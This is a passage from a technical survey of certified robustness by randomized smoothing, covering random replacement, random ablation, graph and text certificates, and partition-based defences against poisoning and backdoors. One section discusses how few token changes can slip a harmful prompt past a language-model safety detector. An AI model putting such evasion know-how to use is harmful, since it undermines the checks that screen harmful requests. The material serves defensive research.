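Remedies for one problem may therefore not help with the other. Blum and colleagues suggest compressing images to fewer dimensions before adding noise, which could help against L-infinity attacks. But if an attacker can change one value without limit, the linearly compressed input can generally change without limit too.

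### Using more than the class frequencies

All of these limits apply to certificates that use only how often the base classifier returns each class. Knowing where it returns each class can rule out some of the worst cases. Dvijotham and colleagues use the full distribution of the network's outputs, which Yang and colleagues estimate takes about 100 times as much computation. Mohapatra and colleagues use the gradient of the smoothed classifier as well as its value. In theory, all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one input would determine its value everywhere, but estimating even the first derivatives takes a great deal of computation.

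Ettedgui and colleagues keep one noise distribution for the smoothed classifier and use others only to probe the base classifier during certification. The extra probes leave predictions unchanged, so they don't reduce accuracy. The usual certificate can miss much of a classifier's robustness. Suppose, for example, that the rival class occupies only a vanishingly thin cone with its tip at the input. No attack can then give that class a majority, but under uniform noise in an L2 ball, the probability of A that the usual certificate guarantees falls towards zero as the dimension grows.

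They also tested whether the usual certificate misses robustness in real networks. If the certificate is the best possible at some input, the probability of A must fall when the noise ball gets slightly larger. On CIFAR-10 it rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a better certificate exists for them. With enough probes, the method comes as close as desired to the true L2 guarantee, but the general proof needs a number of probes that grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge of the decision boundary can reduce that number.

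Extra probes could in principle also help against sparse changes to pixels, because the changes stay within a known range. Without such a range, an attacker can always move a value outside the region that a finite set of probes covers.

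## What does randomly replacing input values achieve?

Random replacement discards an input value in some of the noisy copies and puts an unrelated one in its place, which hides any change the attacker made to it in those copies. Adding noise never removes the value, so a large enough change always remains visible. The certificate that Lee and colleagues derived for random replacement depends only on how many values the attacker changes.

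### Why the size of a change drops out

Suppose each of the d input values takes one of K + 1 levels. A colour channel has K = 255 and a black-and-white pixel has K = 1. Random replacement keeps each value with probability κ and otherwise picks one of the K other levels, all equally likely, so each of those has probability

$$\beta=\frac{1-\kappa}{K}.$$

Before an attacker changes one value, a noisy copy shows its original level with probability κ and the attacker's level with probability β. The attack swaps these two probabilities, and every other level keeps probability β. The total variation distance between the noisy distributions before and after the attack is therefore κ − β (for κ above β), whether the attacker moves the value by one brightness level or from black to white. Under Gaussian noise, this distance tends to 1 as the change grows.

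The levels need no order or spacing, so the scheme also works for words or job titles. The list of levels must be finite, so a defender has to round an unbounded measurement to one of them. The list can still span a very wide range, because the spacing between levels doesn't affect the proof.

### From votes to a certificate

As in the Gaussian proof, the certifier looks for the worst base classifier that returns class A with probability p on copies of the original input. Lee and colleagues find it by filling groups of outcomes:

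1. For each possible noisy copy, divide its probability under the original input by its probability under the attacked input. Put copies with the same ratio in one group.
2. Sort the groups from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Label whole groups A in that order until their total probability under the original input reaches p. The last group may be only partly filled.
4. Add up the probability of the labelled copies under the attacked input. If the total exceeds one half, no base classifier with this p can lose the vote.

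The order matters because copies with a high ratio use up much of p but contribute little after the attack.

For a black-and-white image with κ = 0.8 and one flipped pixel, there are two groups:

| Attacked pixel in the noisy copy | Probability, original input | Probability, attacked input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Flipped colour | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

If p is at least 0.8, the worst classifier returns A on the whole first group, which contributes 0.2 after the attack. The remaining p − 0.8 comes from the second group, where the attack multiplies every bit of probability by four. Class A therefore keeps at least

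$$0.2+4(p-0.8),$$

which exceeds one half when p is above 0.875.

For r flipped pixels, the groups depend on how many of those pixels still show their original colour. The same calculation gives the values of p that a certificate requires, shown here with the requirements of the Gaussian proof at the same flip rate:

| Pixels flipped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement proof | 87.5% | 96.9% | 99.22% | 99.28% | 99.70% | 99.90% |
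| Gaussian proof | 95.4% | 99.1% | 99.82% | 99.96% | 99.992% | 99.998% |

The replacement proof requires almost the same p for three pixels as for four. This is why Lee and colleagues certified nearly the same share of digits for three pixels (53.9%) as for four (52.4%).

### Why the Gaussian proof needs more votes

Adding Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.594 to a pixel and rounding the result to black or white matches random replacement with κ = 0.8. Suppose p is 0.9 and the attacker turns one black pixel white. The Gaussian proof must cover a classifier that returns A whenever that pixel's noisy value is below 0.76. After the attack, this classifier returns A only 34% of the time, so the proof fails.

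To behave this way, a classifier must distinguish a noisy value of 0.7 from one of 0.8. A network that receives rounded pixels cannot, because both values round to white. Even the worst classifier of rounded images still returns A 60% of the time, so the replacement proof succeeds.

The same reasoning applies to every attack on binary data, so the replacement certificate is never weaker than the Gaussian one for the same votes.

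The robust accuracy certified by random replacement can still be far below the true robust accuracy. Compared with Lee and colleagues' exhaustive search on MNIST, it is 3.3 percentage points too low for one flipped pixel and 15.2 points too low for two. Closing that gap requires knowing more about the base classifier than p.

### An exact certificate for decision trees

Each node of a decision tree tests one coordinate and sends the input left or right. If the coordinates are binary, random replacement sends a noisy copy down the original branch with probability κ and down the other branch with probability 1 − κ. The probability of a class at any node is therefore a weighted average of its probabilities in the two subtrees. Computing these averages from the leaves up to the root gives p exactly, without sampling.

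An attacker who flips a coordinate swaps the two weights at the node that tests it. Lee and colleagues allow the tree to test each coordinate only once, so flips in one subtree cannot affect the other. Let m_i(s) be the lowest probability of the correct class at node i when the attacker may flip up to s coordinates tested there or below. If S is the child that the original value leads to and O is the other child, then

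$$m_i(s)=\min\begin{cases}\min_{0\le t\le s}\ \kappa\,m_S(t)+(1-\kappa)\,m_O(s-t)\\[2pt]\min_{0\le t\le s-1}\ (1-\kappa)\,m_S(t)+\kappa\,m_O(s-1-t).\end{cases}$$

The top line leaves the node's coordinate unchanged and divides the budget between the subtrees. The bottom line uses one flip on the node itself, and applies only when s is at least 1. The value at the root is the exact worst case over all attacks, computed without enumerating them.

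Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,513 molecules, each described by 1,024 features that record whether a chemical substructure is present. On the training molecules, the exact worst-case probability differed from the general certificate's by an average of 0.358 for one flipped feature and 0.402 for two. With an ordinary tree, flipping one feature could always change the predicted probability to 0 for a positive molecule or to 1 for a negative one.

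### Colour photographs

On large images, the first obstacle was the amount of computation needed to find the required values of p. Lee and colleagues grouped noisy copies by how many of their d values differ from the original input and how many differ from the attacked one. This gives up to (d + 1)² groups, and d is 150,528 for a 224 × 224 photograph with three colour channels. Many of the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the researchers calculated them exactly using very large integers. Each combination of κ and r took about four days on ImageNet, compared with less than a second on MNIST. The results hold for any image and network of the same input size, so each combination needs to be computed only once.

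Bojchevski and colleagues sped up this computation. A coordinate that the attacker does not change contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels out of the ratio. The r changed coordinates alone give 2r + 1 groups, regardless of image size. The resulting certificate is identical but takes 2.5 milliseconds to compute.

Accuracy is a harder problem. Lee and colleagues report these certified accuracies on ImageNet, where r counts single channel values:

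| κ | r = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 23.4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.4% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 27.0% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 24.8% | 18.2% | 10.0% |

The sudden zeros occur because a finite sample can only establish p up to a limit. At κ = 0.5, certifying against three changed values requires p above 99.9989%, but even 100,000 unanimous votes establish only 99.993%. A lower κ avoids this limit but destroys more of the photograph.

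At κ = 0.2, random levels replace four fifths of the channel values. The scheme treats each channel separately, so only 0.8% of pixels keep all three original values. To certify a change to one whole pixel, the network must give the same answer on about 97.9% of the randomized copies. As Levine and Feizi point out, the network has no information about which values are original, because a random level looks like any other. Hiding the discarded values and marking them as hidden would remove this uncertainty.

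### Separate rates for sparse data

Random replacement has a different weakness on graphs. Cora-ML, a standard test graph, links 2,810 scientific papers by 7,981 citations, so nearly all entries in its grid of possible edges are zero. Flipping every entry with probability 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per paper, to a graph in which the average paper has six. Even with that many added edges, a 1% flip rate gives almost no certificate.

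Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two rates. Their noise turns a zero into a one with probability p₊ and a one into a zero with probability p₋ (neither has anything to do with p, the probability of the top class). A small p₊ keeps the graph sparse, while p₋ can be large. If the attacker adds r_a entries and deletes r_d, let q be the number of attacked entries at which a noisy copy differs from the original. The ratio for that group of copies is

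$$\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q},$$

which gives r_a + r_d + 1 groups to fill.

With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, certifying one deletion requires p above 69.7%, and one addition requires p above 82.5%. If both rates are 0.1, either change requires 94.4%. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the schemes on changes to node attributes, which record the words in each paper's abstract. The classifier was a graph neural network, which labels each node using its own attributes and those of its neighbours. The table gives the largest certified radius, averaged over nodes:

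| Smoothing | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| One rate, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Random ablation, 20% of entries retained | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The limits in the last row differ for additions and deletions because, when the noise only deletes, a noisy copy of the attacked input can match a noisy copy of the original only if the noise removes everything the attacker added. The noise removes all r_a additions with probability 0.8^(r_a), which drops below one half at four, so no certificate can cover more than three additions. Deletions have no such cutoff, but certifying r_d of them requires p above 1 − 0.8^(r_d)/2, which is 94.6% for ten deletions and 99.4% for twenty.

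Certificates for edges are weaker than those for attributes, and added edges are the hardest to certify against. Most nodes have few neighbours, so a handful of false edges can outweigh the real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph networks they tested was really robust, especially to changes in edges. They also point out that deletion certificates are useful when an attacker may already have added edges. If the certificate covers r_d deletions and the attacker added at most r_d edges, the classifier gives the same answer as on the clean graph.

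### Later work on graphs

Several extensions use more of the structure of graphs:

- *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) certifies many nodes at once. An attacker who alters one graph has a single budget for all of them, and each node's prediction depends on only part of the graph.
- *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) varies the noise across the graph for each prediction. It beats the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues on attribute deletions, but for additions its certificates for single predictions had average radii at least 50% smaller.
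- *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) deletes edges and hides attributes at random, so that information from attacked nodes often fails to reach its target.
- *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) lets additions and deletions have different costs in the attacker's budget.

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair each noisy graph before classifying it. It removes edges between nodes with dissimilar attributes and adds edges between nodes with similar ones. This step counts as part of the base classifier, so the proof still applies. With p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 0.8, it raised certified accuracy for 20 deleted edges from 48.8% to 61.4% on Cora-ML and from 51.7% to 60.8% on Citeseer, another citation graph.

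A second component discards votes in which the network has low confidence. This can invalidate the certificate, contrary to a theorem by Lai and colleagues that the certificate remains valid under any such filter. Suppose one edge survives in 20% of noisy copies, and the network confidently votes A in all of them. In the 80% without the edge, the network confidently votes B in 1% of all copies, and the filter discards the other 79%. A then has 20 of every 21 remaining votes, or 95%, and the theorem certifies the prediction against one deletion whenever A's share exceeds 60%. But if the attacker deletes that edge, every remaining vote is for B. Counting discarded votes against A would restore the proof. Without this correction, the higher accuracies reported with the filter, such as 66.7% on Cora-ML, are not validly certified.

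The gains for added edges look much larger. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.6, the noise adds roughly 790,000 false edges to Cora-ML, and the unrepaired network's accuracy falls to 14%. On Citeseer, repair raises certified accuracy against 20 added edges from 14.7% to 70.9%. The repaired network's accuracy without an attack is also 70.9%, which suggests that its predictions barely depend on the edges under attack. The repair relies on node attributes, which this attacker cannot change.

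Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that a network that ignores edges is automatically robust to any change in them. A certificate for edges is therefore useful only if the classifier is more accurate than one that uses attributes alone.

The same test applies to methods that replace random noise with a fixed division of the graph. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) assigns each edge to one of many subgraphs and takes a vote, which gives a deterministic certificate that also covers added and deleted nodes. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for 200 changes. Surviving 200 altered votes takes at least 400 subgraphs, which would leave about 20 edges in each on a graph the size of Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues, who study attacks on the training graph, found that splitting Cora-ML into more than 50 subgraphs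 leaves almost no connections in them. Their method adds predicted edges and labels to each subgraph before training.

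## What does randomly hiding most of the input achieve?

Levine and Feizi's method, random ablation, marks the discarded pixels as hidden, so the network does not have to infer which values are genuine, as it must under random replacement. This slightly weakens the bound in the proof, but the gain in accuracy is much larger. It also puts a fixed limit on the certified radius, and the published results are already close to that limit.

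### Voting over partial images

Each draw keeps k of the image's d pixels, with every set of k equally likely, and hides the rest. The base classifier's prediction on each partial image counts as one vote.

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. If a draw retains none of them, the partial image is the same before and after the attack, and so is its label. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them avoid every changed pixel. The remaining draws make up a share

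$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

Votes can change only in these draws, so the probability of any class moves by at most Δ. If class A had probability p before the attack, it has at least p − Δ afterwards, and it is certain to win when

$$p-\Delta>\tfrac12.$$

Δ is also the total variation distance between the distributions of partial images from the two inputs. A partial image that retains a changed pixel can come from only one of the inputs, while any other partial image is equally likely to come from either.

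Levine and Feizi obtained their best MNIST result with k = 45 of 784 pixels. For r = 8, a draw avoids every changed pixel with probability

$$\frac{739\cdot738\cdots732}{784\cdot783\cdots777}\approx0.622.$$

Δ is therefore 0.378, and p must exceed 0.878.

### A limit that no network can raise

Even a base classifier that returns A on every partial image of the original input gets a certificate only while Δ is below one half. With k = 45 on MNIST, Δ is 0.480 for 11 changed pixels and 0.511 for 12, so the certified radius cannot exceed 11. When k is much smaller than d, a draw avoids all r changed pixels with probability of about e^(−rk/d), which puts the limit at roughly

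$$r\approx\ln 2\cdot\frac{d}{k}\approx0.69\,\frac{d}{k}.$$

Beyond this point, more than half of the draws include a changed pixel. If the base classifier returned B on all of those draws, the vote would reverse, and the certifier cannot rule this out.

Drawing more samples raises the ceiling of Gaussian smoothing, but not this limit. Random replacement has no such limit in theory. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out for text that random replacement can turn any input into any noisy copy. A base classifier with p = 1 must therefore return A everywhere, so no attack can succeed.

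The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for several values of k, with the limit worked out from the formula. All radii are in whole pixels:

| Images | Pixels retained (k) | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| MNIST | 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
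| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 17 |

The formula allows a large certified radius when k is small, but the network makes too many mistakes for the certified radius to reach that limit. Increasing k makes the network more accurate but lowers the limit. On CIFAR-10, the median certified radius reaches the limit at k = 100 and stays at the limit for larger k.

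The ImageNet medians fall well short of the limit mainly because they include misclassified images. Among correctly classified images, the medians are 63, 33 and 16 pixels, compared with limits of 69, 34 and 17. Certifying 33 pixels at k = 1,000 requires p above 98.5%, so at least half of the correctly classified images keep their label in more than 98.5% of draws, even though each draw shows only 2% of the pixels.

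A better network would add almost nothing to the radii of those photographs at the same k. It could classify more photographs correctly or work with fewer pixels. At k = 250, for example, the limit on the radius would be 138.

Smoothing reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With the same network, CIFAR-10 accuracy falls from 93.0% without smoothing to 78.3% at k = 75. Levine and Feizi attribute this to the images being complex but small, so that each pixel carries much of the information about the class. The base classifier also overfits. At k = 75 it labelled 99.3% of partial training images correctly but only 74.1% of partial test images, even though the same image with the same hidden pixels probably never came up twice in training. A larger network reached 75.2% on the partial test images.

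### Why marking the hidden pixels helps

A hidden pixel has to look different to the network from every real colour, so it can't simply be set to black. Levine and Feizi turn each grey value s between 0 and 1 into the pair (s, 1 − s), and use (0, 0) for a hidden pixel. White becomes (1, 0) and black becomes (0, 1), and no grey value gives (0, 0). Each channel of a colour image is encoded the same way, so the network receives six channels instead of three.

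A simpler marker for hidden pixels works nearly as well. When Levine and Feizi filled hidden pixels with the average pixel value of the training set, the median radius fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on each. Few real pixels have exactly the average value, so the network can still distinguish them from hidden ones.

For the same p, random replacement gives a stronger certificate than hiding. Chen and colleagues prove this for texts in which each word has the same chance of being masked or replaced. Random replacement is equivalent to hiding values slightly more often and then filling each gap with a random value, which is sometimes the original one. Filling the gaps can only make the original and attacked inputs harder to tell apart.

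With 256 brightness levels, this advantage is tiny. In Levine and Feizi's example, one channel value changes in an ImageNet photograph. Random replacement that keeps each value with probability 10% requires p above 59.6%. Random ablation of single channel values has the same threshold when it retains 9.6% of them.

The ablated copy gives the network far more information about the original than a copy made by random replacement does. If all brightness levels are equally likely, each retained value provides 8 bits, for a total of 116,168 bits, compared with about 50,590 bits under random replacement. Real photographs are not uniformly random, so the ratio is only illustrative. But marking the gaps cannot put the network at a disadvantage, because it could always fill them with random values itself.

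### Attacking the MNIST classifier

The Pointwise attack, which does not use gradients, needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat the k = 45 classifier, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence in the comparison. Levine and Feizi ran the attack from ten random starting points on each of 275 images, and counted an abstention by the classifier as a success for the attacker.

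The 31 pixels are far more than the 11 that any certificate of this type could cover. After such an attack, only about 15% of draws avoid every changed pixel, and the average draw retains 1.8 of them. The proof assumes the attacker controls the label of every draw that includes a changed pixel, but in practice one or two altered pixels among 45 often leave the label unchanged. The gap may also be partly due to the attack, since a stronger one might need fewer than 31 pixels.

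### Keeping the right answer in the top three

Image-recognition services and search engines often return several answers, so a user may only need the correct one to be on the list. Jia and colleagues extended random ablation to this case. Let m be the number of answers returned, and let b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ b_m be upper limits on the probabilities of A's m strongest rivals. Class A stays on the list if

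$$p-\Delta>\min_{1\le t\le m}\frac{b_{m-t+1}+\dots+b_m+\Delta}{t}.$$

To remove A from the list, an attacker has to raise the probabilities of m rival classes to at least A's. The attack can add at most Δ to the total probability of any group of rivals. If the group's average probability after this increase is still below A's guaranteed probability, at least one rival in the group ranks below A.

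For example, let p be 0.6 and let the three strongest rivals have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. On ImageNet with k = 1,000, changing 17 pixels gives Δ = 0.29. A keeps at least 0.31, while the three rivals together have at most 0.64. At least one of them therefore has 0.213 or less, so A stays in the top three. A is not guaranteed to stay first, because the strongest rival could reach 0.49.

Even at p = 1, guaranteeing the top position requires Δ below one half, while guaranteeing a place in the top three requires Δ below three quarters. For k = 1,000 on ImageNet, the looser requirement raises the limit from 34 changed pixels to 68. On CIFAR-10 with five changed pixels and k = 50, Jia and colleagues certified the correct class as the top answer on 63.6% of images and as one of the top three on 78.0%.

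The certificate for a single answer is also provably tight. The worst base classifier returns A on every draw that retains a pixel the attacker will change, and returns the runner-up on those draws after the attack. This classifier is consistent with the estimated probabilities, so no larger radius holds for every base classifier. For m above 1, a better proof could increase the radius by at most one pixel.

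Most of their improvement for a single answer comes from better estimates of the class probabilities. Levine and Feizi, like Cohen and colleagues, gave the runner-up all the probability that A did not have. Jia and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit p_B for the runner-up, using confidence intervals that hold for all classes at once. The condition then becomes

$$p-p_B>2\Delta.$$

With p = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, this allows Δ up to 0.3, where the older condition allows only 0.2. On 500 test images from each collection, the new estimates raised certified accuracy as follows:

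| Images | Estimates | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower limit on p only | 70.4% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All classes at once | 74.6% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | Lower limit on p only | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet | All classes at once | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |

Each class probability is a whole multiple of $1/\binom{d}{k}$, so Jia and colleagues also round the estimated limits to such multiples in the defender's favour. The multiples are so closely spaced that the rounding made a negligible difference.

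### Networks for partial inputs

Levine and Feizi used ordinary convolutional networks, which process hidden and visible regions alike. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) uses a transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and can skip those that are entirely hidden. The paper addresses patch attacks and keeps a connected part of the image visible. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) explains that keeping scattered pixels instead gives poor certificates against patches because it doesn't use the patch's shape.

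Skipping hidden squares would barely help random ablation. When 1,000 scattered pixels are visible in a 224 × 224 photograph, a 16 × 16 square contains five visible pixels on average, and fewer than one square in a hundred is completely hidden. No one appears to have published a better base classifier for scattered pixels in 2025 or 2026.

Masking suits text better. Language models such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained to predict masked words, so they already have a marker for hidden words and can handle incomplete text. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, mask a fixed share of the words in each text. On AG News, a collection of short news items, they masked 90% of the words and still classified 91.1% of the items correctly. On single sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 83.3% with 70% of the words masked and fell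 to chance with 90% masked. A sentence's sentiment often depends on one or two words, and heavy masking usually hides them.

Zeng and colleagues report median certified radii of five words for the news items and two for the film reviews. Both appear to be one too high. They also list a median of one for film reviews with 20% of the words masked, which is impossible because one changed word would remain visible in 80% of the copies. Their published algorithm raises the radius after every successful check and returns the first value that fails, which would explain the error. Correcting it would give medians of four and one. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran the method on AG News with 80% of the words masked and found a median of two, where Zeng and colleagues had reported three.

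The proof has another problem. Zeng and colleagues replace Δ with βΔ, where β is the probability that the base classifier returns A on copies of the original text that retain at least one of the attacked words. This is valid if β refers to the words the attacker chooses, but they estimate β from random words, and in their experiments they set it equal to p.

Suppose each copy keeps 30% of the words in a favourable review. The base classifier outputs "positive" whenever the word "love" is visible, and in 70% of the copies without it. Then p is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. Their condition gives 0.79 − 0.79 × 0.3 = 0.553, which certifies the review against any one-word change, even though an attacker can reduce the "positive" vote to 49% by replacing "love" with a word that always makes the classifier output "negative". The original condition, with β = 1, gives 0.79 − 0.3 = 0.49, so it correctly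 does not certify the review.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, apply masking to search engines to guarantee that no document outside the top results can enter them by changing some of its words. They report certifying over 20% of candidates in top-ten rankings against changes to up to 30% of the text. Levine and Feizi's bound could support the 30% figure only if each masked copy kept a single word, because two retained words both escape the changes at most 49% of the time.

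### Certifying a detector of harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues certify language models that check whether a prompt is harmful. They mask each token (a word or part of a word) independently with probability h. All r changed tokens then disappear with probability h^r, so 1 − h^r takes the place of Δ. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if its average score over the masked copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least τ. The certificate therefore requires

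$$p-(1-h^r)\ge\tau,$$

where p is the average score for the original prompt.

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, h is 0.1, so nine tokens in ten stay visible. With τ = 0.5, this h could not certify against even one changed token. They set τ to 0.000046, which allows up to four, because 0.1⁴ is 0.0001, still above τ. On 50 harmful requests, hiding tokens gave an average certified radius of 2.00 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o and 1.82 for one based on Llama-3-8B. Replacing tokens at random gave 2.02 and 1.54. The theoretical advantage of random replacement nearly vanishes when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so differences in p determine which method certifies the larger radius.

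With a threshold this low, a detector that gives yes-or-no answers may flag an attacked prompt on only one copy in about 22,000, so the defender has to run at least that many copies to have a reasonable chance of noticing the attack. When Chen and colleagues raised τ to 0.1, the average radius in their test fell to zero.

Much larger radii would not make sense for such short requests. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens each request could lose and still be harmful, and the average was 2.12. At larger radii, the L0 ball includes harmless requests that a detector should let through.

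### Inserted and deleted words

L0 distance compares two texts position by position, so they must have the same length. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a text has six different words, removing the first and adding a new one at the end changes all six positions, but the edit distance is only 2.

Each substitution counts as one edit, so a certificate for edit distance r also covers any r substituted words. An L0 certificate for text, however, does not cover even a single inserted word, such as "not".

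CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them and closes the gaps, so texts of different lengths can produce the same copy. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" can both shrink to "film good". If the method deletes each word with probability h, the requirement depends on the type of edit:

- **Substitutions:** All r changed words disappear with probability h^r, as with masking, so p must exceed 3/2 − h^r.
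- **Insertions:** A copy of the attacked text loses all r new words with probability h^r, and otherwise looks like a copy of the original. A keeps at least h^r·p, so p must exceed 1/(2h^r).
- **Deletions:** Copies of the original that lose the r deleted words match copies of the shortened text. A loses at most (1 − p)/h^r of the shortened text's votes, so p must exceed 1 − h^r/2.

With 90% deletion and six edits, these requirements are 96.9%, 94.1% and 73.4%. Substitutions are the hardest to certify against, and their formula also gives the radius for any mixture of edits.

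Huang and colleagues compared deletion with masking, using the same language model and each method's best setting:

| Texts | Masked or deleted | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking (L0) | Median radius, deletion (edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam e-mails | 90% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
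| LUN (unreliable news) | 90% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 95% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

Deletion covers more kinds of attack than masking at an equal or larger radius, and was more accurate on every dataset except AG News, which has the shortest texts. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage there because it preserves the text's length, which may help classification. On longer texts, the many mask markers may interfere with classification.

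The spam and LUN medians are already at the limit for 90% deletion, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Deleting more words would raise the limit, but short texts could then become unreadable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate depend on the length n of the text:

$$h(n)=\max\!\left(h_{\min},\,1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

When the masking rate is above its minimum, about k words remain visible regardless of the text's length. If k is 25, masking hides 75% of a 100-word text and 97.5% of a 1,000-word text. The certificate can cover at most two substituted words in the first text and 27 in the second.

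A variable deletion rate complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. AdaptDel's proof starts from the longest sequence of words that the original and altered texts share in the same order. Any copy made only from these words can come from either text, but with different probabilities. The ratio of these probabilities depends on how many words the copy retains, so the certifier groups copies by that number and fills the groups from the least favourable ratio upward, as in the proof for random replacement. The result depends only on the numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the certifier can check every combination within the budget.

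On four text collections, AdaptDel and a version that tunes k separately for different length ranges raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over CERT-ED and masking, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The largest increase corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

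## Can fixed groups of inputs take the place of random sampling?

Random ablation runs one network on as many as 100,000 random selections of an input's coordinates, because there are too many possible selections to try them all. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, uses a few dozen fixed selections that do not overlap and trains a separate small model on each. It runs each model only once per input and gives a deterministic certificate. The certificate also covers an attacker who has tampered with the training data.

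### One vote per changed coordinate

One alternative to random sampling is to divide the d coordinates into T disjoint groups and train one submodel on each. A submodel receives only the coordinates in its own group, both in training and in use. Each submodel votes for a class, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes.

Changing one coordinate alters the input of exactly one submodel, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner A to its closest rival B, which cuts A's lead by two. If A has n_A votes and B has n_B, the certified radius is

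$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-\mathbf 1[B<A]}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The bracketed term accounts for ties. Each class has a fixed number, and the class with the lower number wins a tie, so A's lead counts as one vote smaller if B has the lower number.

Suppose 25 submodels vote 18 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C. A leads by 13, so the certificate covers six changes. These could cut A's lead to 12 to 11, and a seventh could put B ahead. With votes of 18, 6 and 1, six changes could produce a 12–12 tie. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the radius is six if that class is A and five if it is B.

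The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the groups, because the proof already assumes that every changed coordinate lies in a different group. With T groups, the certified radius cannot exceed T/2, so even a unanimous vote of 25 groups certifies only 12 changed coordinates.

### Tampered training data

Each coordinate's training values also go to only one submodel, so an attacker who rewrites an entire column of the training table can change only one vote. The certificate therefore extends to poisoning, in which the attacker alters training data, and to backdoors, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later triggers it by changing the test input.

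The certificate counts distinct coordinates. If the attacker alters the columns in a set U of the training data and the coordinates in a set V of the test input, the answer stays the same as long as

$$|U\cup V|\le r.$$

Someone who alters features 3 and 7 in training and features 7 and 9 at test time has altered three features, because feature 7 counts once and the number of altered training records does not matter. This way of counting suits the sensor network described earlier, where a hijacked device can corrupt its readings both before and after training. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of test images against changes at any 25 pixel positions, which could mean 1.25 million altered pixels across the 50,000 training images. RAB, an earlier defence against the same combination of attacks, uses Gaussian noise and covers at most three arbitrarily changed pixels in total.

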